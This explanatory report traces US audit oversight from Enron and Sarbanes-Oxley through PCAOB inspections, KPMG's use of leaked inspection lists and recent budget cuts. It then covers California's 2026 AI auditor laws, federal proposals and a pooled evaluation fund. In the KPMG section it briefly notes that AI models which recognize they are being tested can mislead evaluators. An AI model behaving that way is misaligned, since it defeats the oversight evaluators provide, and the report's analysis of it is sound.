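From 1977 the accounting profession ran a peer review program in which one firm examined another's methods and some of its audits every three years. The big firms reviewed one another, so a harsh reviewer could expect the same in return, and no leading firm ever failed a review. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review around the start of 2002, a month after the bankruptcy of Enron, a Houston energy company that Andersen had audited for 16 years. Enron had kept large debts out of its accounts.

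In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. The total was about 0.6 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of $9.3 billion, but Enron was a major client of the Houston office that audited it. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop Enron. They noted that its accounting was aggressive and that the fees it paid could reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep it as a client. When one of Andersen's accounting experts objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took the expert off the account.

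Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents as federal scrutiny of the company increased. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and that August it stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Its former consulting arm had already split off and become Accenture, whose AI business now assesses Anthropic.

Andersen's collapse left four large audit firms: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. These Big Four now audit companies that make up about 80 percent of the value of the American stock market. Closing another would leave many large companies without an auditor, which limits how severely regulators can punish any of them.

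### The Sarbanes-Oxley reforms

Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers and inspects audit firms, sets standards and imposes fines. It must inspect firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years. No more than two of its five members may be accountants.

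The board gets most of its money from a yearly fee on listed companies and brokers. For 2026 the fee totals $306 million, of which public companies pay $280.3 million, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). Companies pay in proportion to their market value, so one with 0.1 percent of the total market value would owe about $280,000. Audit firms cannot withhold this money, and Congress does not have to vote on it. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, approves the board's budget and appoints its members. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could also remove them without giving a reason.

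Sarbanes-Oxley also moved the power to hire and pay the auditor from a company's executives to a committee of independent directors. It barred auditors from selling an audit client most kinds of consulting, including bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems and running internal audits. They may still sell tax advice if the committee approves.

The lead partner on an audit must now hand over to a colleague after five years, though the firm can keep the client for decades. The European Union generally makes large companies change firms after ten years, with extensions in some cases. The argument for changing firms is that an auditor in the eighth year of a ten-year limit has two more years of fees to protect, while one with no limit may have decades. A new firm also checks the old one's work as it takes over.

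Opponents of mandatory audit firm rotation argue that a new auditor knows the company least in its first years and may miss more problems then. When GAO surveyed the profession in 2003, large audit firms expected the first year under a new firm to cost over 20 percent more than later years. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board raised the idea again in 2011. Two years later the House voted by a wide margin to bar the board from requiring rotation. The bill never became law, but the board dropped the plan.

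### Evidence that inspections improve audits

Inspectors examine the auditor's working papers to see whether the evidence supports the opinion the auditor signed, but they do not audit the company again. They also look at the audit firm as a whole, including its ethics, training and how it pays partners, according to National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now*. They choose most of the audits they inspect because something about the company looks risky.

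The effect of inspections is difficult to measure within the United States because every auditor of a listed company became subject to them. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, avoided this problem by studying foreign companies listed there. The board must inspect their auditors too, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux could therefore compare auditors who faced inspection with those who did not, all under the same American rules.

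Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Lamoreaux found no visible difference between the two groups before inspections began, which makes it less likely that auditors in countries that allowed inspections were already better. The effect appeared even in countries that already had their own audit regulator.

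The governments that refused inspectors did not do so at random, however, and their countries may have later diverged from the others for unrelated reasons. The measures of quality are also indirect. An auditor who fears an inspector may issue more warnings out of caution, including some about companies that were never in danger.

Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied foreign auditors' clients that were not listed in the United States, across 55 countries. The board had no power to inspect these clients' audits, but those audits also improved after the auditor's first inspection, and by more than they had in response to the threat of inspection. Inspecting some of an auditor's work can therefore improve the rest, presumably because the auditor changes its methods for all clients.

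Investors seem to have trusted companies' earnings figures more under the new regime. Inspections reached different companies at different times, and *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) found that a company's share price reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings once the regime covered it.

### Rates of seriously deficient audits

The board's best-known statistic is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the rates for the six largest firms, and the board's staff calculate the rate for all firms.

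| Deficient audits, by inspection year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |

The Big Four's combined deficiency rate was 12 percent in 2020 and 16 percent in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. It rose to 26 percent in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. Inspectors faulted a much higher share of the brokerage audits they chose in 2025, 66 percent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

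A deficient audit does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, notes that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six firms led a company to correct its accounts. The rates in the table imply that about 39 of the 312 were deficient. The defense is fair but limited, because companies correct only the errors that somebody finds, and finding them is the auditor's job.

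The rates also depend on which audits the inspectors pick. Suppose a firm does 100 complex audits and 900 routine ones, and 40 of the complex audits and 45 of the routine ones are deficient. The true rate is 8.5 percent. If inspectors review 50 complex audits and 10 routine ones, they will find about 34 percent deficient. If they review 20 complex and 40 routine, they will find about 17 percent deficient, even though the firm has changed nothing.

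### KPMG and the stolen inspection lists

In 2013 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) found nearly half of the KPMG audits it inspected deficient. KPMG, one of the three firms that did most of the first platform audits in Europe, tried to lower that rate by finding out in advance which audits the board would inspect. It recruited a supervisor from the board. According to the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018), the supervisor downloaded confidential files before leaving and told senior people at KPMG which clients the board meant to inspect that year. An inspector still at the board kept supplying information, then joined KPMG as well. A third board employee allegedly leaked more inspection plans while looking for a job there.

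Before the inspectors arrived, KPMG staff used the lists to review and revise their work papers on at least seven banks, though the firm had already signed those audits. The scheme ran from 2015 to February 2017. The firm admitted the facts and paid a $50 million penalty, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The same settlement covered cheating on training exams, some of which an earlier SEC order had required. Auditors shared answers and lowered the pass mark, and some passed with less than a quarter of their answers right.

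Sarbanes-Oxley was meant to prevent audit firms from using money to influence their overseer, and in this case it did. Nobody bribed the inspectors, and KPMG had no influence over the board's budget, but it could offer inspectors jobs. The board needs people who understand large audits, most of whom come from the large firms and can return to work there. An inspector who hopes to work for a firm has a reason to help it long before anyone asks for confidential information. The leaks were collusion between individuals, but they grew out of regulatory capture through inspectors' career prospects.

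The damage went beyond the seven banks. Inspections also improve the audits that aren't inspected, because a firm normally can't tell which ones the board will choose. Once KPMG knew which ones, it could repair those few files and leave the rest alone, and the board would have mistaken the result for progress. AI models that recognize when they are being tested can mislead their evaluators in the same way.

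The board later sanctioned the head of KPMG's audit business for failing to act after learning of the leaks in 2016 and 2017, as POGO's *Financial Regulator Flexes Its Weakness* recounts. An AI equivalent of the board would face the same problem with a much smaller pool of specialists.

### Abolition attempt and budget cuts

Project 2025, a set of conservative policy proposals for a new administration, recommended eliminating the PCAOB. In 2025 the House included this in its tax and spending bill, but the Senate removed it. The board's chair left in July 2025, and that month the SEC's chairman, Atkins (2025), invited applications for all five seats. The SEC then replaced four of the five members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor.

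The PCAOB's 2026 budget fell by 9.4 percent to $362.1 million. According to its *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*, staff would number 817 by the end of the year, down from 864. Board members' pay fell by about half. In November 2026 the board approved a $350 million budget for 2027 (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). If the SEC agrees, the 2027 budget will be about 12 percent smaller than the 2025 budget, before inflation. Staff costs are about three-quarters of the budget, so deeper cuts would probably mean fewer inspectors. Canadian Accountant, citing the Financial Times, reported that the SEC was pressing for such cuts and that the board planned to substantially reduce its inspection staff of roughly 500.

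Enforcement slowed first, after the board's chair left in 2025. The board completed 28 cases over audit work that year before the departure and five afterward, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). Cases completed before the departure accounted for over 98 percent of the year's $17.6 million in penalties. In August, Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026) reported that the board also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

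Inspections have changed less so far. The board inspected 171 firms and parts of more than 800 audits in 2024 (PCAOB, *Staff Update 2024 Inspection Activities*, 2025), and 143 firms and 780 audits in 2025 (Jha, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, 2026). The number of firms varies anyway, because most are due for inspection only once in three years. At each of the Big Four, inspectors reviewed 64 audits in 2025, the same number as in 2024 or slightly more.

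### Are the 2025 results too good?

The findings have caused more suspicion than the number of inspections. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the board for 12 years, argued in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that the fall from 20 to 8 percent was implausible. Extending the earlier trend would have given 14 to 17 percent, and Kramer put the odds of a chance result at 1 in 14,000.

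A firm has 30 days to challenge a draft inspection report, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) can remove findings before it publishes. The firm can then appeal to the SEC. Kramer noted that the Big Four's reports had all carried the same date the year before, but this time their dates were spread over two months. EY's came last and showed the steepest improvement. The PCAOB's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, and neither body has said whether they recused themselves. One law firm told its clients that there had never been a better time to challenge the PCAOB's findings.

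Kramer admits that this is speculation about a confidential process, and some evidence is against it. The board's acting chair reported better preliminary results in 2025, before the new members arrived. Rates also fell steeply at smaller firms with less political influence, including from 52 to 18 percent at large American firms outside the global networks. The Big Four's rate was 12 percent as recently as 2020, so 8 percent is low but not extraordinary. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Real improvement probably explains part of the fall, but outsiders cannot tell how much, because the drafts are secret. The companies' audit committees could ask their auditors what the drafts contained, and Congress could probably demand the drafts themselves.

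### The case for cutting and the case against

The reformers' best argument is that the board had grown faster than its work. Christina Ho, then a member, wanted deeper cuts than the board approved. In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, Ho said that the budget had risen by about 40 percent between 2022 and 2025, although the board had underspent by an average of more than 7 percent a year since 2018. About 27 percent of its enforcement orders concerned lapses such as unfiled forms. Ho estimated that the number of registered American audit firms had dropped by nearly a quarter since 2021, and blamed the decline on harsh treatment of small firms. If firms keep leaving, small companies will have fewer auditors to choose from. Atkins likens the fee to a tax on public companies. Peirce (2023), an SEC commissioner, had earlier asked whether the SEC and the board were duplicating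 each other's oversight.

Ho also argued that if rising deficiency rates had justified a bigger budget, falling rates should justify a smaller one. This argument is less convincing because inspections may have brought the rates down.

Defenders of the board respond that it costs little compared with the markets it protects and that its expertise would take a long time to replace. In a budget statement published by the PCAOB, one member stressed that the board had spent 20 years building a staff of more than 500 experienced inspectors. George Botic, the acting chair when the cuts passed, defended both the board and its smaller budget. He said that spending in 2025 was already about 6 percent below plan and that the new budget would still pay for every inspection the law requires.

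The Sarbanes-Oxley Act sets how often the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board must inspect each firm, but not how many audits it must review there. If the board lost 30 percent of its 500 inspectors, it could still comply by visiting every firm on schedule and either reviewing about 550 audits instead of 780 or spending 30 percent less time on each.

The board's new plan also shifts attention from individual audits to firms' systems of quality control, according to the PCAOB's *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan*. Checking these systems could be efficient because they affect every audit a firm does, as long as inspectors still open enough files to see whether the systems work. Europe's platform auditors showed the risk of checking systems alone when they confirmed that procedures existed but said little about the results. In CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis addresses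 the board's credibility problem*, Logothetis said inspections would concentrate on each company's main risks and might cover more files. At Coca-Cola, a former client of his, that would mean looking mainly at income tax. Narrower reviews would let a smaller staff open as many files as before, but they would miss faults in the parts of an audit that nobody had marked as risky.

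## California's 2026 laws on AI auditors

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register with the state, and SB 813, which lets the state designate the most expert ones as "independent verification organizations" (verifiers). Neither law requires companies to hire an auditor. California has begun to regulate AI auditors while there are still very few of them, whereas Congress put accounting auditors under a public board only after Enron collapsed.

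### Which audits the laws cover

AB 1405 applies to a "covered AI audit," meaning a check of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. From January 1, 2029, nobody in California may sell or conduct such an audit without registering, according to a legal summary published by Mondaq. Auditors register with the Government Operations Agency by listing their qualifications, their written procedures and the laws they audit against. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Each report must state its scope and limits, the results, remedies for any faults, and whether the company followed its own safety standards.

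That definition probably covers checking whether a developer follows the safety plan it published under SB 53. It may not cover testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, because such a test measures the model and not the company's controls. METR and SecureBio might therefore be able to continue much of their work without registering.

SB 813 seems better suited to evaluators like these. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), describes a verifier as an auditor with proven expertise in assessing an AI system's risks. But it defines an auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, and also lets verifiers register without auditing compliance with state law. The agency will have to decide whether an organization that only tests models can qualify.

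An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards for AI systems, a legal minimum and a more demanding one, according to a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813* (2026). Verifiers would have judged whether a system substantially exceeded the minimum. The enacted law sets criteria for auditors but does not direct the state to write safety standards for the systems they audit. Auditors applying for designation propose their own benchmarks and methods. A designation will show that the state considers an auditor competent, but it won't show that a model the auditor approved is safe.

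### Deadlines after the governor's order

Newsom moved up the timetable on September 18 with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| November 16, 2026 | The agency sends the governor recommendations for stronger laws |
| January 1, 2027 | SB 813 takes effect |
| May 1, 2027 | The agency publishes the criteria and application procedure for verifiers (the law allowed until January 1, 2028) |
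| December 1, 2027 | The agency sets up the registry and begins registering auditors |
| January 1, 2029 | Only registered auditors may conduct covered audits |

Mondaq gives the registry's deadline as May 1, 2027 in one place and December 1, 2027 in another. The order ties May 1 to the section of the code on verifiers and December 1 to a different section, so December 1 appears to be correct.

Many audits will start before any of these rules apply. The leading companies have agreed under the White House accord to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Those auditors could work for eleven months before the registry opens and two years before registration becomes compulsory.

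### Safeguards against capture

AB 1405 bars an auditor from conducting a covered audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. This rule could apply to conflicts that a limit on audit fees would miss. For example, if Accenture's checks on Anthropic's safety commitments count as a covered audit, the agency might have to decide whether Accenture's sales of services built on Claude are such an interest. But the rule sets no numerical limit, such as a maximum share of income from one client, so its strength will depend on how the agency interprets it.

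SB 813 lets a verifier take payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but a developer can still hire someone else the following year, as X did after FTI's critical audit. Evaluators who take no payment feel a similar pressure. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to a CalMatters story on the state's November recommendations.

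Auditors also cannot evaluate their own earlier work. Goodfire, for example, could not later conduct a covered audit of the corrections it is now helping OpenAI make.

The limit on former staff bars an auditor from assigning any individual who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the previous 12 months. A former safety manager at a developer could audit the same safety program 13 months after leaving, possibly while still holding shares in the company, unless the conflict rule prevented it. As Mondaq describes it, the limit does not restrict auditors who hope to be hired by the company they are auditing. KPMG exploited the same kind of weakness when it recruited inspectors from the PCAOB.

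SB 813 requires only verifiers, not all registered auditors, to report every year to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after designation. In the report, they must describe any change in their funding that bears on their independence, but they need not state what share of their income each developer provides. They can redact trade secrets if they describe and justify the redaction.

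The last safeguard is removal. The agency may investigate alleged violations of AB 1405, strike an offender from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. It can also end a verifier's designation for reasons including conflicts of interest, misrepresentation and poor cybersecurity. From 2029, removal would end an auditor's covered work in California, so the threat is serious if auditors believe it. Suppose one client is worth $600,000 to an auditor and removal would cost it $3 million in future work. Filing a false report to keep the client would then be profitable unless the chance of being caught is above 20 percent ($600,000 ÷ $3 million).

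Gujarat's pollution board could also take away an auditor's certificate, and false reports were common until someone began repeating the measurements. SB 813 doesn't provide for such back-checks. If the agency mostly waits for allegations, its enforcement could be as weak as New York City's. The agency told the Senate Committee on Appropriations that the program would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the committee's analysis, *AB 1405* (2025), which covers an earlier version of the bill. That could pay for some investigators, but the estimate included building and running the program.

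Companies will still choose their own auditors, since neither law assigns them. Early versions of SB 813 would have made designations expire after three years unless the state renewed them, but the enacted text sets no term. AI companies will also help shape the criteria. The agency's working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, while consumer and labor groups are among those the agency consults "as appropriate." Engineers know what an auditor can realistically check, but they also work for the companies the auditors will examine.

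### From a legal defense to a piece of evidence

Since nobody has to buy an audit, demand depends on what a company gains from one. An earlier version of SB 813 would have had private bodies certify AI models and made certification an affirmative defense. If an AI system injured someone or damaged property, its developer could escape liability by proving that the system had been certified.

The next version weakened this to a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, under which a court would assume that the developer of a certified model had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. By July 2026 the committee's summary of the bill listed no legal benefit. The enacted law restored a small one. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that a company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating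 factor, but calls the provision's exact meaning unclear.

To see what the change does to demand, suppose a developer has a 5 percent chance each year of facing a $200 million lawsuit, and a 40 percent chance of losing it without an audit. If a presumption of reasonable care halved the chance of losing to 20 percent, an audit would save the developer an average of

0.05 × $200 million × (0.40 − 0.20) = $2 million a year

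If an audit that is merely relevant lowers the chance of losing to 36 percent, it saves $400,000. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, the presumption would have justified a level 2 audit at $1 million or a little more. The enacted rule would justify only a level 1 audit near the bottom of the $300,000 to $600,000 range. The lawsuit figures are invented, and a developer may want an audit for other reasons, such as to reassure investors or business customers. But the weaker reward probably means fewer and shallower audits.

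The stronger reward would have given companies a strong reason to look for the cheapest and most lenient certifier, because a certificate would have shifted the burden of proof however thorough the audit was. Certifiers would have earned more by certifying more models, so each would have been tempted to relax its requirements. Under the enacted rule, a court can ask who did the audit and how thorough it was, which gives companies some reason to pick an auditor that a judge would respect.

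Developers still have another reason to seek a lenient auditor. AB 1405 requires audit reports to set out the faults found, and an injured person's lawyers may be able to obtain those reports. Employers in New York had a similar reason to hide audits with bad ratios. This risk matters little to a developer that expects a clean result, but one that suspects a serious fault may prefer a lenient auditor or none.

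### Reasons for and against the laws

Supporters see regulated auditors as a first step. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry cannot be left to "grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Fathom, a policy nonprofit that had advocated licensing verifiers since 2025, sponsored SB 813, and various AI safety groups supported it. CNBC reported that Anthropic backed both bills in August and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them. Supporting the bills placed little burden on either company, because the laws don't require them to do anything.

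Several technology trade associations opposed SB 813. The Business Software Alliance did not oppose an early version of AB 1405 when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reviewed it, but warned that audits are costly and that the auditing industry was still developing. The cost argument has less force against a law that leaves audits voluntary. The concern about an immature industry is harder to dismiss, because the state has to write criteria for work that auditors are still working out how to do.

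The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly built system of assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people." The early versions of SB 813 illustrate the danger, since they would have given a company protection in court before anyone knew how reliable the certificates were.

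### The state's recommendations of November 2026

Newsom's order also asked whether California should go further, including by requiring all large developers to place designated verifiers on site for periodic audits. The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated November 16, and Newsom released it two days later. According to the governor's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing through training, development and deployment. The summary does not mention permanently placing verifiers inside companies. However, the report does recommend that verifiers get enough access to the models, and testing during training would be hard without frequent access.

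UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that verifiers would need a license, would turn the state's standards into tests and would give regulators their unredacted findings. Access to those findings would be a marked improvement on the current placements at OpenAI, because regulators could check what the company had removed from the published version.

On capture, the CalMatters story also reports that the state could revoke the licenses of verifiers that lack independence or skill, and that it should consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself. The Gujarat trial included this kind of assignment, but California would have far fewer qualified auditors to choose from.

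The report also recommends a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, to help fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. The surcharge would make audits more expensive, and the money would not go to the auditors or their regulator. If the state makes audits compulsory, companies can't avoid the surcharge by skipping them, but they could still lower it by choosing shorter audits. A charge on developers' revenue would not give them that incentive.

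Legislators can start introducing bills on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Until a bill passes, the verifiers the state designates in 2027 will have only voluntary clients.

### The FRONTIER Act and Amodei's proposals

Representatives Lori Trahan (D) and Jay Obernolte (R) introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, which would bring independent verification organizations into federal law. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, which helped draft the bill, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the big developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff." OpenAI supports the verifier provision and prefers federal requirements to state ones. A single national rule would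 spare developers from hiring different auditors for different states, but it could also prevent states from requiring more if it overrode their stricter laws.

If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in the next Congress, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. If every Democrat voted for an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 11, along with about 40 Republicans in the House. Wiblin thinks the 60 Senate votes are probably within reach, but that a veto would be very hard to override without weakening the bill.

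In a June 2026 essay quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, Dario Amodei compared advanced AI models to airplanes and called for compulsory testing. A qualified third party would test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government would block or reverse the release of any model that failed to meet high safety standards. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* also proposed evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training.

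Anthropic published more detailed proposed rules alongside the June essay. Within six months of enactment, developers would have to work regularly with at least one independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted risk report and the company's most capable models. The evaluator would publish a review stating any disagreement with the report's main claims. Except to protect confidential information, the developer generally could not restrict what the evaluator published, including criticism of the company's conduct during the review. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI gives an assessor considerably less freedom because it restricts the use of what employees say.

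Under Anthropic's rules, however, developers would still choose their own evaluators, as they do now. A compute threshold would also miss capable models that were trained efficiently. Axios reported that David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture," meaning that large companies were shaping rules to their own advantage. That suspicion is reasonable in principle, since a $600,000 audit would burden a start-up far more than Anthropic. It is less convincing if the rules exempt small companies, and Anthropic would also be submitting its own releases to a government veto.

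### A pooled fund and what happens when a developer leaves

None of these plans settles who should pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes one body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that companies no longer select their own. Under an earlier proposal by Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie in Tech Policy Press, each leading developer would pay 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund. In July 2025 that came to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, and it would rise with investment. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period.

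Koivula and Tlaie take their model from Germany. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen set up an inspection association that grew into the first TÜV, one of the bodies that now inspect cars and medical devices. The businessmen had a direct interest in preventing explosions, and AI developers have a similar interest in avoiding a disaster that would discredit them all. But each developer also gains if its rivals pay for the checks and it does not.

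A rough example shows how much a voluntary fund depends on its largest members. Suppose five developers spend $100 billion, $80 billion, $60 billion, $40 billion and $20 billion a year, and each contributes 0.05 percent of its spending. They pay $50 million, $40 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million, or $150 million in all. The fund breaks even if it spends $60 million on fixed costs, such as test development, security and administration, and $18 million on assessing each company.

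| Who pays | Income at 0.05% | Cost of full assessments | Rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | $150 million | $150 million | 0.050% |
| All but the smallest | $140 million | $132 million | 0.047% |
| All but the largest | $100 million | $132 million | 0.066% |
| All but the two largest | $60 million | $114 million | 0.095% |

When the largest developer leaves, the fund loses a third of its income, but its costs fall by only 12 percent. It can keep the same rate and cut spending on each remaining company from $18 million to $10 million, which makes the assessments much shallower. Or it can raise everyone's rate by about a third, which gives the second-largest developer a reason to leave. If that developer also leaves and the rate stays at 0.05 percent, the fund can pay its fixed costs but has no money left for assessments.

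When the smallest developer leaves, the fund has a surplus, but coverage falls from five companies to four, and the company that left may be the one that most needs checking.

If the largest developer left, a reserve equal to one year's full income could cover the $32 million yearly shortfall for more than four years. Members could also promise several years' contributions in advance. The surest remedy is a legal duty to pay, like the fee on listed companies that finances the PCAOB. Developers could no longer leave, and the fund could penalize a company that retaliated against an assessor, a penalty Koivula and Tlaie also want. A voluntary fund can do little to such a company because it can quit.

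Even a compulsory levy would need a better base than capital spending. A developer that rents chips from a cloud company has much less capital spending than one that builds its own data centers, so it could owe almost nothing while training equally powerful models. A levy on total computing spending, rented or owned, would treat the two alike. The fund would then need someone to check each company's reported computing costs.
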